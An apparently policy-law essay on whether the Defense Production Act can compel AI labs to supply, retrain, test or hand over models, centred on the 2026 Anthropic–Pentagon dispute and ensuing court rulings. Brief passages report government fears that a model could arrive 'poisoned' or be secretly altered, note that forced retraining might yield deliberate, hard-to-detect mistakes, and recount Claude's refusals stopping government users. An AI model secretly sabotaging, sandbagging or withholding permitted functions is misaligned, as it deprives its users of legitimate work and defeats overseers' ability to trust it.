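A testing condition would probably raise fewer legal problems than a revenue share, because the Act covers rights in inventions and does not regulate who may examine a model. A lab that accepted the condition in advance would also have a weak takings claim, as with the pesticide data. The terms would need to be specific. They could cover every model trained with the public resource, including versions without refusal training, and give testers white-box tools on the lab's premises for a fixed number of weeks before release. They should also bind any company that later buys the lab or the model.

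How much a lab will concede depends on what it would lose by walking away. If a lab spends $10 billion a year, a $200 million agreement covers 2% of its costs, and it can refuse terms it dislikes. But if a federal site with its own power supply would let the lab open a data centre six months early, and each month is worth $300 million, the site is worth $1.8 billion to the lab. The lab would then have good reason to accept $50 million of compulsory testing in return. The agency would have to secure the lab's agreement to testing before signing the lease, because the lab has little reason to agree to anything more once the data centre is running.

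## How the Defense Production Act works and how it has been used

The Defense Production Act lets the government make a company accept a contract it does not want. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. The government's power under the Act to take property outright lapsed in 1953, but it can still have its orders filled first, direct where scarce goods go, pay for new factories and collect information.

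### Metal rationing and the steel seizure

*Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) lists the Act's seven original titles, of which three remain. The other four let the president requisition property, set price and wage ceilings, settle labour disputes and control credit.

Officials first tried to steer metal to arms makers with priority ratings, but a rating only decides whose order is filled first and doesn't limit how much anyone orders. From July 1951, the Controlled Materials Plan rationed steel, copper and aluminium by quantity. Each agency estimated what its programmes needed, officials divided the expected supply among the agencies every quarter, and the agencies allotted their shares to contractors. In 1953 Congress limited the Act's power over civilian markets to special cases of shortage. It also let four other titles of the Act lapse, including the requisition title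 at the end of June.

The requisition power was still in force in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on his constitutional powers. Two statutes, one of them the Defense Production Act, allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and argued that the Act's procedure was too slow for the crisis.

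The Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Black wrote for the Court that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave the president the power to seize the mills. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes. Courts now rely more on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with the will of Congress. The owners got their mills back, and a strike of more than seven weeks followed.

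Congress can still authorise a seizure after *Youngstown*, provided that the government pays for what it takes. But a president who seized a company's technology without a statute would probably lose in court. The president's case would be weaker than Truman's in one respect, because Congress has since let the Act's requisition power expire, and a court could treat that as a decision that presidents should not have it. The government would reply that Congress did not forbid seizures by letting the power lapse. It might also cite the Selective Service Act of 1948, which still lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces.

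### Priority orders

Title I begins with the priorities power, which the government uses most. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may give priority to any contract he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and require any company he finds capable of the work to accept it. The power does not cover employment contracts, so an order could not force a company's engineers to work. "National defense" includes energy, space, homeland security, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure as well as military programmes.

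A 2012 executive order divides the power among six departments. Five handle food, energy, health, civil transport and water, and the Commerce Department handles everything else, presumably including software. Commerce lets the Defense Department and other agencies give their own contracts priority ratings. The power can be used only for programmes that the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate for national defence.

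The agency then sends the company a rated order, which must contain a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature or name, and a statement that the order is for national defence (Department of Commerce, 2025). An order missing any of these is an ordinary order. The rating is either DO, which takes precedence over unrated work, or DX, which takes precedence over both DO orders and unrated work. A company has to delay other customers' orders only if it cannot otherwise meet the rated delivery date. It must also place rated orders with its US suppliers for whatever it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain, though the rules do not apply abroad.

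The Defense Department rates roughly 300,000 orders a year, and most suppliers treat the ratings as routine. A sheet for industry from NDIA, a defence trade association, gives mine-resistant vehicles as an example. Civilian agencies use ratings too. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months after the 2017 hurricanes, mostly to rebuild housing and restore power.

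The company has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. In an emergency, the Code of Federal Regulations allows deadlines as short as six hours. The company cannot charge more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, but the Act protects it from damages claims if compliance makes it break a promise to another customer. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reproduces the grounds on which it may refuse altogether, as long as it treats its customers alike:

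- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Acceptance would violate another order or regulation that Commerce has issued under the Act or related laws.

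These grounds come from the Commerce Department's regulations, not from the Act, and they apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The department can therefore override them, though a company could argue in court that an order for something it has never sold goes beyond the Act.

A person who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the prison term matters more to its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

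The Act has occasionally forced suppliers to serve a customer they would rather have dropped. In January 2001, President Clinton ordered natural gas companies to keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility so close to bankruptcy that they doubted it would pay. President Bush extended the order into February. The companies already sold natural gas, so the order did not require them to offer a new product.

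### Allocations

Title I also gives the president an allocations power, which allows him or her to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he or she considers necessary or appropriate. Congress added services only in 1991. On paper, this is the broadest power left in the Act. A priority order needs a buyer and a product, whereas an allocation order can require a company to stop making something or to use its factory for another purpose.

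The Commerce Department's rules, in eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, narrow the power considerably. Officials may allocate only when priority orders would not secure enough supply, or would disrupt normal economic activity severely and for a long time. They must first write a plan that names the goods, the sources and the duration, and that assesses the effect on civilian buyers. They must also spread the burden equitably among suppliers. An order can take three forms:

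- A set-aside reserves capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived.
- A directive requires or forbids particular actions.
- An allotment caps the quantity that may go to a particular use.

Before officials can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the commerce secretary must make two further findings, and the president must approve them. The first is that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. The second is that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting civilian supply enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

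The grounds on which a company may refuse a rated order do not apply to allocation orders. A company that cannot fully comply with an allocation order must immediately explain why and do as much as it can until Commerce changes or cancels the order. The penalties are the same as for rated orders.

Presidents have hardly used this power since the Korean War. A smaller system continued to reserve some metals for defence contractors until the 1980s, but rationing never returned to its 1951 scale. The main recent example came in April 2020, when FEMA stopped companies from exporting certain masks, respirators and surgical gloves without its approval. That rule, which lasted until mid-2021, kept finished goods in the country but did not require anyone to make or reveal anything new. Because there have been so few orders to challenge, courts have had little occasion to decide how broadly the terms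 "services", "facilities" and "conditions" apply.

### Subsidies, information and voluntary agreements

Title III offers companies money, which they may decline. Agencies can lend, guarantee loans, promise to buy a product, subsidise its production or install equipment in a private factory. Recipients may be in the United States, Canada, Britain or Australia. Before an agency makes purchases or pays subsidies, the president must personally determine that the item is essential to national defence, that US industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, and that the purchase or subsidy is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it. If the total under one determination would exceed $50 million, Congress must authorise it. The president can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall.

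Title VII lets the president compel the disclosure of information by demanding reports, subpoenaing records, taking sworn testimony and inspecting a company's "premises or property" (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*). The president has delegated this power to the commerce secretary. Officials must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. The inquiry must also help administer or enforce the Act, which includes studying what US industry can produce. President Biden used this power in 2023 to require reports from developers of large AI models.

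A company can usually send a certified copy of a document instead of handing over the original. If it defies a subpoena, a court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. A wilful violation carries the same fine and prison term as under Title I. Officials must keep information confidential if the company asks, unless the president determines that secrecy would harm national defence. An official who wilfully leaks confidential information faces the same criminal penalty.

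Most inquiries under the Act are surveys. In November 2026, the Defense and Commerce departments announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what holds back 3D printing in defence production, according to a government release that Newsroom America reposted.

Title VII also lets competitors plan together without breaking antitrust law. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* requires the president to first find that conditions could be a "direct threat" to national defence or to the programmes that prepare for it. The president can delegate the talks to Senate-confirmed officials, who must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before they approach companies. The Attorney General must then find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Participation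 is voluntary, and companies that take part gain a defence against antitrust suits over what they do within the agreement.

FEMA set up such an agreement for pandemic supplies in August 2020 (*Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*, Federal Register, 2020). A 2026 Federal Register notice describes another, for a consortium of nuclear fuel companies. On 11 June 2026, President Trump made the "direct threat" finding again, over munitions and supply chains, in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Hegseth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

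### The pandemic orders

On 18 March 2020, Trump found that ventilators and protective equipment met the Act's test for controlling the civilian market, and he gave the health department the power to prioritize orders and allocate supplies. Nine days later he told the department to use the Act on General Motors (GM). The company was already preparing to build ventilators with Ventec Life Systems, a small manufacturer that had supplied the design. In April the department ordered 30,000 ventilators for $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each, and GM and Ventec completed the order around the end of August.

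The threat may have sped up the contract, but GM had started work without it. To build Ventec's machine, GM needed the smaller company's drawings, parts list and engineers as well as factory space, and Ventec had agreed to share all three.

The department also placed a $646.7 million rated order with Philips for 43,000 ventilators, to be delivered by the end of the year. It cancelled the rest of the order after about 12,300. By then, hospitals needed far fewer than officials had feared.

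Masks posed a different problem because much of the supply came from abroad. In early April, Trump invoked the Act against 3M, which makes N95 respirators. Within days the company agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its factories in China. The Act gave the administration leverage over 3M in the United States but no authority over those factories, so delivery depended on the company's cooperation and on China allowing the exports.

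For vaccines, priority ratings mostly helped manufacturers get supplies such as filters and pumps. In December 2020, Pfizer agreed to sell the government another 100 million doses, with 70 million due by the end of June 2021 and the rest by the end of July. In return, the government agreed to help it get materials, and in February 2021 the Biden administration extended Pfizer's priority to filling pumps and filtration units. These orders also caused a shortage of Horizon Therapeutics' drug for thyroid eye disease, because the contractor that made it had to give production slots to COVID-19 vaccines.

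Neither the Trump nor the Biden administration used the Act to make Pfizer or Moderna teach another company how to make its vaccine, although campaigners and some legal scholars urged Biden to do so. In March 2021, Merck agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The companies shared the technology voluntarily, and the government used the Act to help equip Merck's plants. The pandemic orders are therefore good evidence that the Act can speed up the supply of a product, but they do not show that it can force an unwilling company to share its know-how.

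### The turn to subsidies

Apart from routine military ratings, the government has recently used the Act mostly for subsidies under Title III. Levin found no sign that anyone used that title from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. The Defense Department had four active Title III projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024. Congress provided about $952 million for such projects over the ten fiscal years to 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least $13.1 billion for the Act as a whole since then, although $10 billion of that was pandemic money that agencies could also spend under the other titles. The Defense Department asked for another $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027.

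Biden used Title III for munitions and clean energy, and Trump has used it for minerals, natural gas and other energy projects. In October 2026, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported money for a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York. The administration also promised funds to raise refinery output and lower fuel prices, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that experts doubted this would work.

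A recent exception may be the Energy Department's order to restart oil production at the Sable Offshore pipeline in California. The Congressional Record's *Defense Production Act* index lists House remarks from March 2026 about the order. If the order relies on Title I, it is a much more forceful use of the Act than a grant, though it still involves restarting existing equipment.

### Expiry and reform

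Most of the Act is temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. In December 2025, Congress extended the Act to 30 September 2026. A stopgap law then extended it to 11 December, using a clause that appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

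The priorities, allocations and subsidy powers will end on 11 December unless Congress acts first. The provisions on voluntary agreements and protection from damages claims have no expiry date. The power to gather information continues, by its own wording, for two years after the Act ends, and the government can still prosecute earlier violations. Congress could renew the Act through the annual defence authorisation bill, as it did in 2018 and 2025. Industry groups want to use the same bill to renew a cybersecurity law that expires on the same day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

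H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would renew the Act for longer, until September 2031, but it had no Senate counterpart as of mid-August. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president invoke Title I only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The committee's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), appears to add the emergency requirement only to the clause on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so routine ratings on military contracts would apparently need no emergency. The bill would also limit such control to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

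The bill would delete the words "or appropriate" across all of Title I, so an order would have to be necessary for national defence. It would also raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

Critics who want a narrower Act object partly to favouritism. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" to subsidise industries they prefer. Other critics object that the government distorts markets when it chooses which products to support. The range of projects, from clean energy to gas pipelines, partly supports this complaint, but it applies much more to Title III than to compulsory orders. H.R. 7688 would address it only partly. The bill would bar the government from using Title III to acquire 15% or more of a company's shares, but it would also raise the cap on unspent money carried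 over from year to year from $750 million to $2 billion.

Supporters of a broad Act reply that shortages often become visible before anyone declares an emergency, and that a factory can take years to build. Some members of Congress complained in 2020 that Trump was too slow to invoke the Act. Others now want to broaden its definition of national defence, and one Senate bill would add housing to it. An emergency requirement might not restrain a determined president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are in force.

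Another clause of H.R. 7688 would loosen the Act by letting agency heads waive or revise the relevant regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies" under Title I. Those regulations contain the rule that lets a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, so an agency might be able to set that rule aside for a technology it urgently wanted.

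## Applying the Defense Production Act to AI models

President Biden was the first to use the Defense Production Act on developers of frontier models, and he used it only to get information. In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its model Claude on the military's terms. The administration never issued the order but tried to bar the company from federal work, and the resulting lawsuits concern that ban. The judges therefore did not have to decide what the Act can require of an AI company, but the evidence they collected makes that question much easier to think about.

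### The 2023 reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, probably more than anyone had used at the time. Each company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Companies did not have to hand over the weights or let officials run the model.

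In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make this routine. Companies would report each quarter on any large training run they planned for the next six months and have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

Republicans had called the reporting duty an overreach, and their legal objection had some merit. Most earlier Title VII inquiries surveyed industrial capacity, while this was a standing duty to report on safety. Rozenshtein thinks the precedent both helps and hurts a company in Anthropic's position. After 2023, such a company can hardly argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but a duty to answer questions is very different from a duty to supply a model.

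### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the military had Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, supplied through partner companies. The terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and could not alter a model or shut it down once it was running on the Defense Department's systems.

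In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a military platform. The department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar language into all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

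According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, department spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If he described that meeting correctly, the military's worry is easy to understand, because an officer facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a company's permission.

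Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and the department's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

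Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google are both large military contractors, and Anthropic runs its models in their data centres. The administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act.

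A day later, OpenAI announced its own classified contract, which it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, much as Anthropic had wanted. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because it ties the limits to laws and policies that the government can change. That would explain why the department accepted OpenAI's limits and not Anthropic's.

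### What the courts decided

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* describes two letters the department sent on 4 March, each relying on a different statute. Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier whose technology might open government systems to sabotage. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one earlier public use of either, a 2025 order against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Challenges under one of the statutes go straight to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to file two cases, which it did on 9 March.

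In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a contract position that a company states openly. She found that the department's whole case rested on a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Hegseth announced the designation. The department's rules assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract.

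The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this, and the government then argued instead that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do that if they wanted to, and that Anthropic differed from them only in its public criticism. She concluded that the government had punished the company for speech protected by the First Amendment and had not given it a hearing first. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

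The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion under the other statute, section 4713 of title 41. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The wording probably helped the government, because section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system and does not mention an adversary. The section also lets officials act before giving notice if the need is urgent.

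Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) makes the strongest case for the government. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and its refusals had stopped government users more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Department of War unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might redesign Claude to withhold functions the military considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On free speech, the court held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

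Lin had discounted both incidents. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. In the dispute over the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. These facts make sabotage look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against the department's narrower complaint that it could not predict what the model or its maker would do. Thayer (2026) presses that complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the ruling gave too little weight to operational uncertainty. He filed a brief for the government, as Rozenshtein did for Anthropic.

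A supplier's unreliability is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude in non-military work. In the summary of its ruling, the D.C. Circuit defends only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain. Together, the two decisions let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but bar it from enforcing the wider boycott and bar the main agencies involved from carrying out Trump's ban.

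Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its warning that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The full court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would take the case. Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

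The two sides seem to have come closest to a settlement on 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had described the company as an unacceptable national security threat.

### From priority access to the weights

According to Rozenshtein, if Hegseth had issued the order, its legality would have depended on whether the Act lets the government demand something a company does not already make, and whether the order made such a demand.

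Federal agencies, including FEMA, have taken the view that the Act can force a company to accept a contract for a product it does not ordinarily supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court whose work Rozenshtein draws on, argues that if Congress had meant that, it should have said so clearly. Baker is also wary of the allocations power, whose language he describes as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

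The major questions doctrine would help Anthropic here. Courts applying it refuse to read powers of great economic or political importance into vague statutory language. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not allow him to impose tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein report that Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three justices, saw no exception for national security laws and treated the lack of historical precedent as a warning sign. That warning sign would also apply to the allocations power, which presidents have barely used since the Korean War.

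The government has two reasonable replies. First, the Defense Production Act is explicitly a law for directing industry, so Congress plainly meant to authorise some compulsion. Second, an order to one supplier, under an agreement worth at most $200 million, is much smaller than a tariff on the whole country's imports. The second reply weakens as the government demands more, because a power to redesign any frontier model would be important however small the first contract was.

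| Order | Existing product or new one? | Power that would apply | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority API access | Existing | Priorities | Upheld |
| Access without contractual limits | Disputed | Allocations, or priorities if Commerce overrides its refusal rules | Close, perhaps leaning towards the government |
| Access for government testers | Existing for an API, often new for white-box tools | Priorities, with Title VII for test records | Upheld for an API, uncertain for white-box tools |
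| Retraining without safeguards | Probably new | Priorities or allocations | Probably blocked |
| Delivery of weights | New, unless the company already supplies hosted copies | Allocations | Probably blocked for a copy the government can modify |

The government could most easily use the Act to order priority API access, since agencies already use it this way for software and IT services. Such an order would not have helped Hegseth, however, because the access would have come with Anthropic's usual terms.

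The order he most likely had in mind would have removed those terms. The government would argue that Claude without the two restrictions is the same model with the same weights, and that the allocations power lets the president set whatever conditions he considers necessary. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. It could also cite the Commerce Department rule that lets a company refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, though Commerce can override the rule. Charlie Bullock, who has written about how the Act applies to AI, said neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocations language arguably favours the government.

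Facts that later emerged in Lin's court strengthen the government's side of this argument. The usage policy was purely contractual, Anthropic had already loosened it for the military, and in the negotiations it gave up most of the remaining restrictions. Terms that a company changes from customer to customer look less like part of the product. The order would also have been for permission more than delivery, since the department already had Claude running on its systems and lacked only the right to use it for two purposes. But the Commerce Department's allocation rules would still be an obstacle, because they deal with scarcity and Claude was not scarce.

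Access for government testers depends on what they need. The Defense Department already tests each Claude model before using it, with prompts that imitate real tasks. A civilian agency could buy API access under a rated order and run its own tests. It would first have to show that the testing served an approved national defence programme, which should be possible for tests of whether a model can help someone attack critical infrastructure. If the company's terms forbade some of those tests, the agency would face the same dispute over contract terms that Hegseth did.

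White-box tools are harder to obtain this way, because a lab that keeps them for its own staff could invoke the rule against orders for items it makes only for its own use. A lab that lends them to other testers, however, would struggle to call them a new product. Title VII is a partial substitute because it lets officials demand records and inspect premises. Officials could use it to get the lab's own test results, as Biden's order tried to do. But the inquiry would have to serve the purposes of the Act, and the power to inspect a company's property may not extend to running experiments on its model.

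### Forced retraining and free speech

To remove the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, the government would need to order a retrained model, which Rozenshtein considers much more like a new product. The government can point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes work needed to develop a critical technology. It could also argue that Anthropic already makes special models for national security users, such as Claude Gov, so another would not be a new kind of product. That second argument might support an order for a version with fewer refusals in, say, intelligence work, but it is much weaker for a model without safeguards, because Claude Gov kept some of them.

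The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, saying the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The better-known case, in California, ended without a ruling after the FBI got into the phone another way. In both cases the government relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. The Defense Production Act gives the government a firmer basis, because Congress wrote it to compel production. Rozenshtein still expects that judges may be reluctant to make a company build something that conflicts with its product.

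Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. The company would compare choosing how a model should behave to an editor's choice of what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

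The D.C. Circuit unintentionally gave this argument some support in its opinion. To show that Anthropic controls Claude's behaviour, the court described how the company trains the model on a written "constitution" of principles, and quoted Amodei saying that this gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A company that instils values in a model has a better claim to be expressing something than one that only tunes it for accuracy.

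The government could answer that only officials would see the output of a retrained model on a classified network, and they would know that the government had ordered the changes. It could also quote Amodei's other reason for refusing autonomous weapons, that Claude is not reliable enough, which is an engineering judgement rather than a message. Anthropic would have a stronger speech claim over surveillance, where it objected on principle. A court might well avoid the constitutional question by holding that the Act does not authorise forced retraining.

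Even a valid order would need willing engineers, because the priorities power does not cover employment contracts. The government could fine the company or prosecute its executives, but it could not make a researcher do the work well. Half-hearted retraining could produce a model that refuses less but makes more mistakes, and the military would have trouble telling whether the mistakes were deliberate.

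### An order for the weights

An order for a model's weights would be hard to justify under the Act. Labs with closed models do not sell their weights, so the Commerce Department's rules would let them refuse the order. The Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and a court could treat an order for a permanent copy as a requisition. The government would have to rely on the allocations power and argue that weights are "materials", which the Act defines broadly enough to include products and technical information about using them. Weights might fit that definition, but the major questions doctrine would be a stronger objection to this order than to any other on the list. The lab could also seek compensation for a taking.

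But Claude Gov blurs the distinction between API access and delivery. By Lin's account, Anthropic provides a model to the department or its main contractor and cannot access it afterwards. A deployed model doesn't change, so an upgrade means approving and installing a new one. In effect, the department or its contractor already runs its own copy on computers that Anthropic does not control. An order for the next Claude Gov model, on the same platform and with the same protections, would be for an existing product, and a court could uphold it on much the same grounds as an order for priority API access.

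Such a copy would prevent the company from cutting off the government's access by closing an account. It would not necessarily let officials extract the file, inspect the model's internals or retrain it, because the hosting arrangement can deny users access to the weights. A lab that wanted to avoid setting a precedent for delivery would have reason to be careful about what it offers on classified systems, since selling something to one defence customer makes it easier for the government to order the same thing for another.

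### The threat as leverage

Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made Anthropic give in. Baker observes that having a potential power can be enough for the government to get results through consultation. By the time of the ultimatum, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. There is no good evidence that they did so out of fear of the Act, and Anthropic did not give in.

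One reason may be that an order under the Act was the milder of the two threats. The government would have paid for the service, and the Act would have protected Anthropic from damages claims by customers it had to delay. The company could also have told its staff and the public that it was being forced to comply. Bullock expected it to comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary block, which can take days. The designation, by contrast, threatened customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. The fine for disobeying the Act is tiny compared with that loss, though executives could also face prison.

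The designation was also easier to carry out, at least at first, because the government can stop buying a product on its own but needs the supplier's help to retrain a model. That may be why the administration switched, although neither Trump nor Hegseth gave this as a reason.

Making both threats at once weakened them. Lin reasoned that invoking the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that the company endangered it. The government's best reply is that a supplier can be both essential and dangerous. A military that depends on one model is more vulnerable if the model fails or its maker withdraws, and Endrias and Rozenshtein concede that a supplier with a veto over some uses creates a single point of failure. This reply addresses unreliability but is weak on sabotage, because a company forced to supply a model would have more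 reason to tamper with it than one that had signed a contract freely.

The government's later conduct did not help its position. Hegseth announced that the military could keep using Claude for up to six months, and US forces reportedly used it in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's post. In court, the department said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting Hegseth's terms on 27 February would not have saved the company, and companies have little reason to comply with a threat if they may be punished anyway.

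When the government carried out the threat, it also lost some of the access it wanted. The Treasury and other agencies stopped using Claude within days, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. By April officials were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model, which had unusually strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it. Anthropic shared that model by agreement, without any order under the Act.

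If the administration tried to use the Act on Anthropic, the company would quote Trump's February post: "We don't need it, we don't want it". The government would also have to explain why the military must have Anthropic's model after persuading the D.C. Circuit that it was too risky to use. Another lab would not have those arguments and, having seen what happened to Anthropic, might accept a demand for unrestricted use sooner. But it would have the same reason to accept a much smaller request, such as access for government testers, before anyone threatened it. In either case, the powers Hegseth would need expire on 11 December unless Congress renews them.

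## Access obtained in 2026 through export controls and voluntary agreements

In 2026 the US government got more from AI companies through voluntary agreements and export controls than through threats to use the Defense Production Act. By autumn, federal agencies were testing several labs' new models before release and had a say in which other organisations received the strongest ones. They did this without a compulsory licence or a production order, and without paying compensation.

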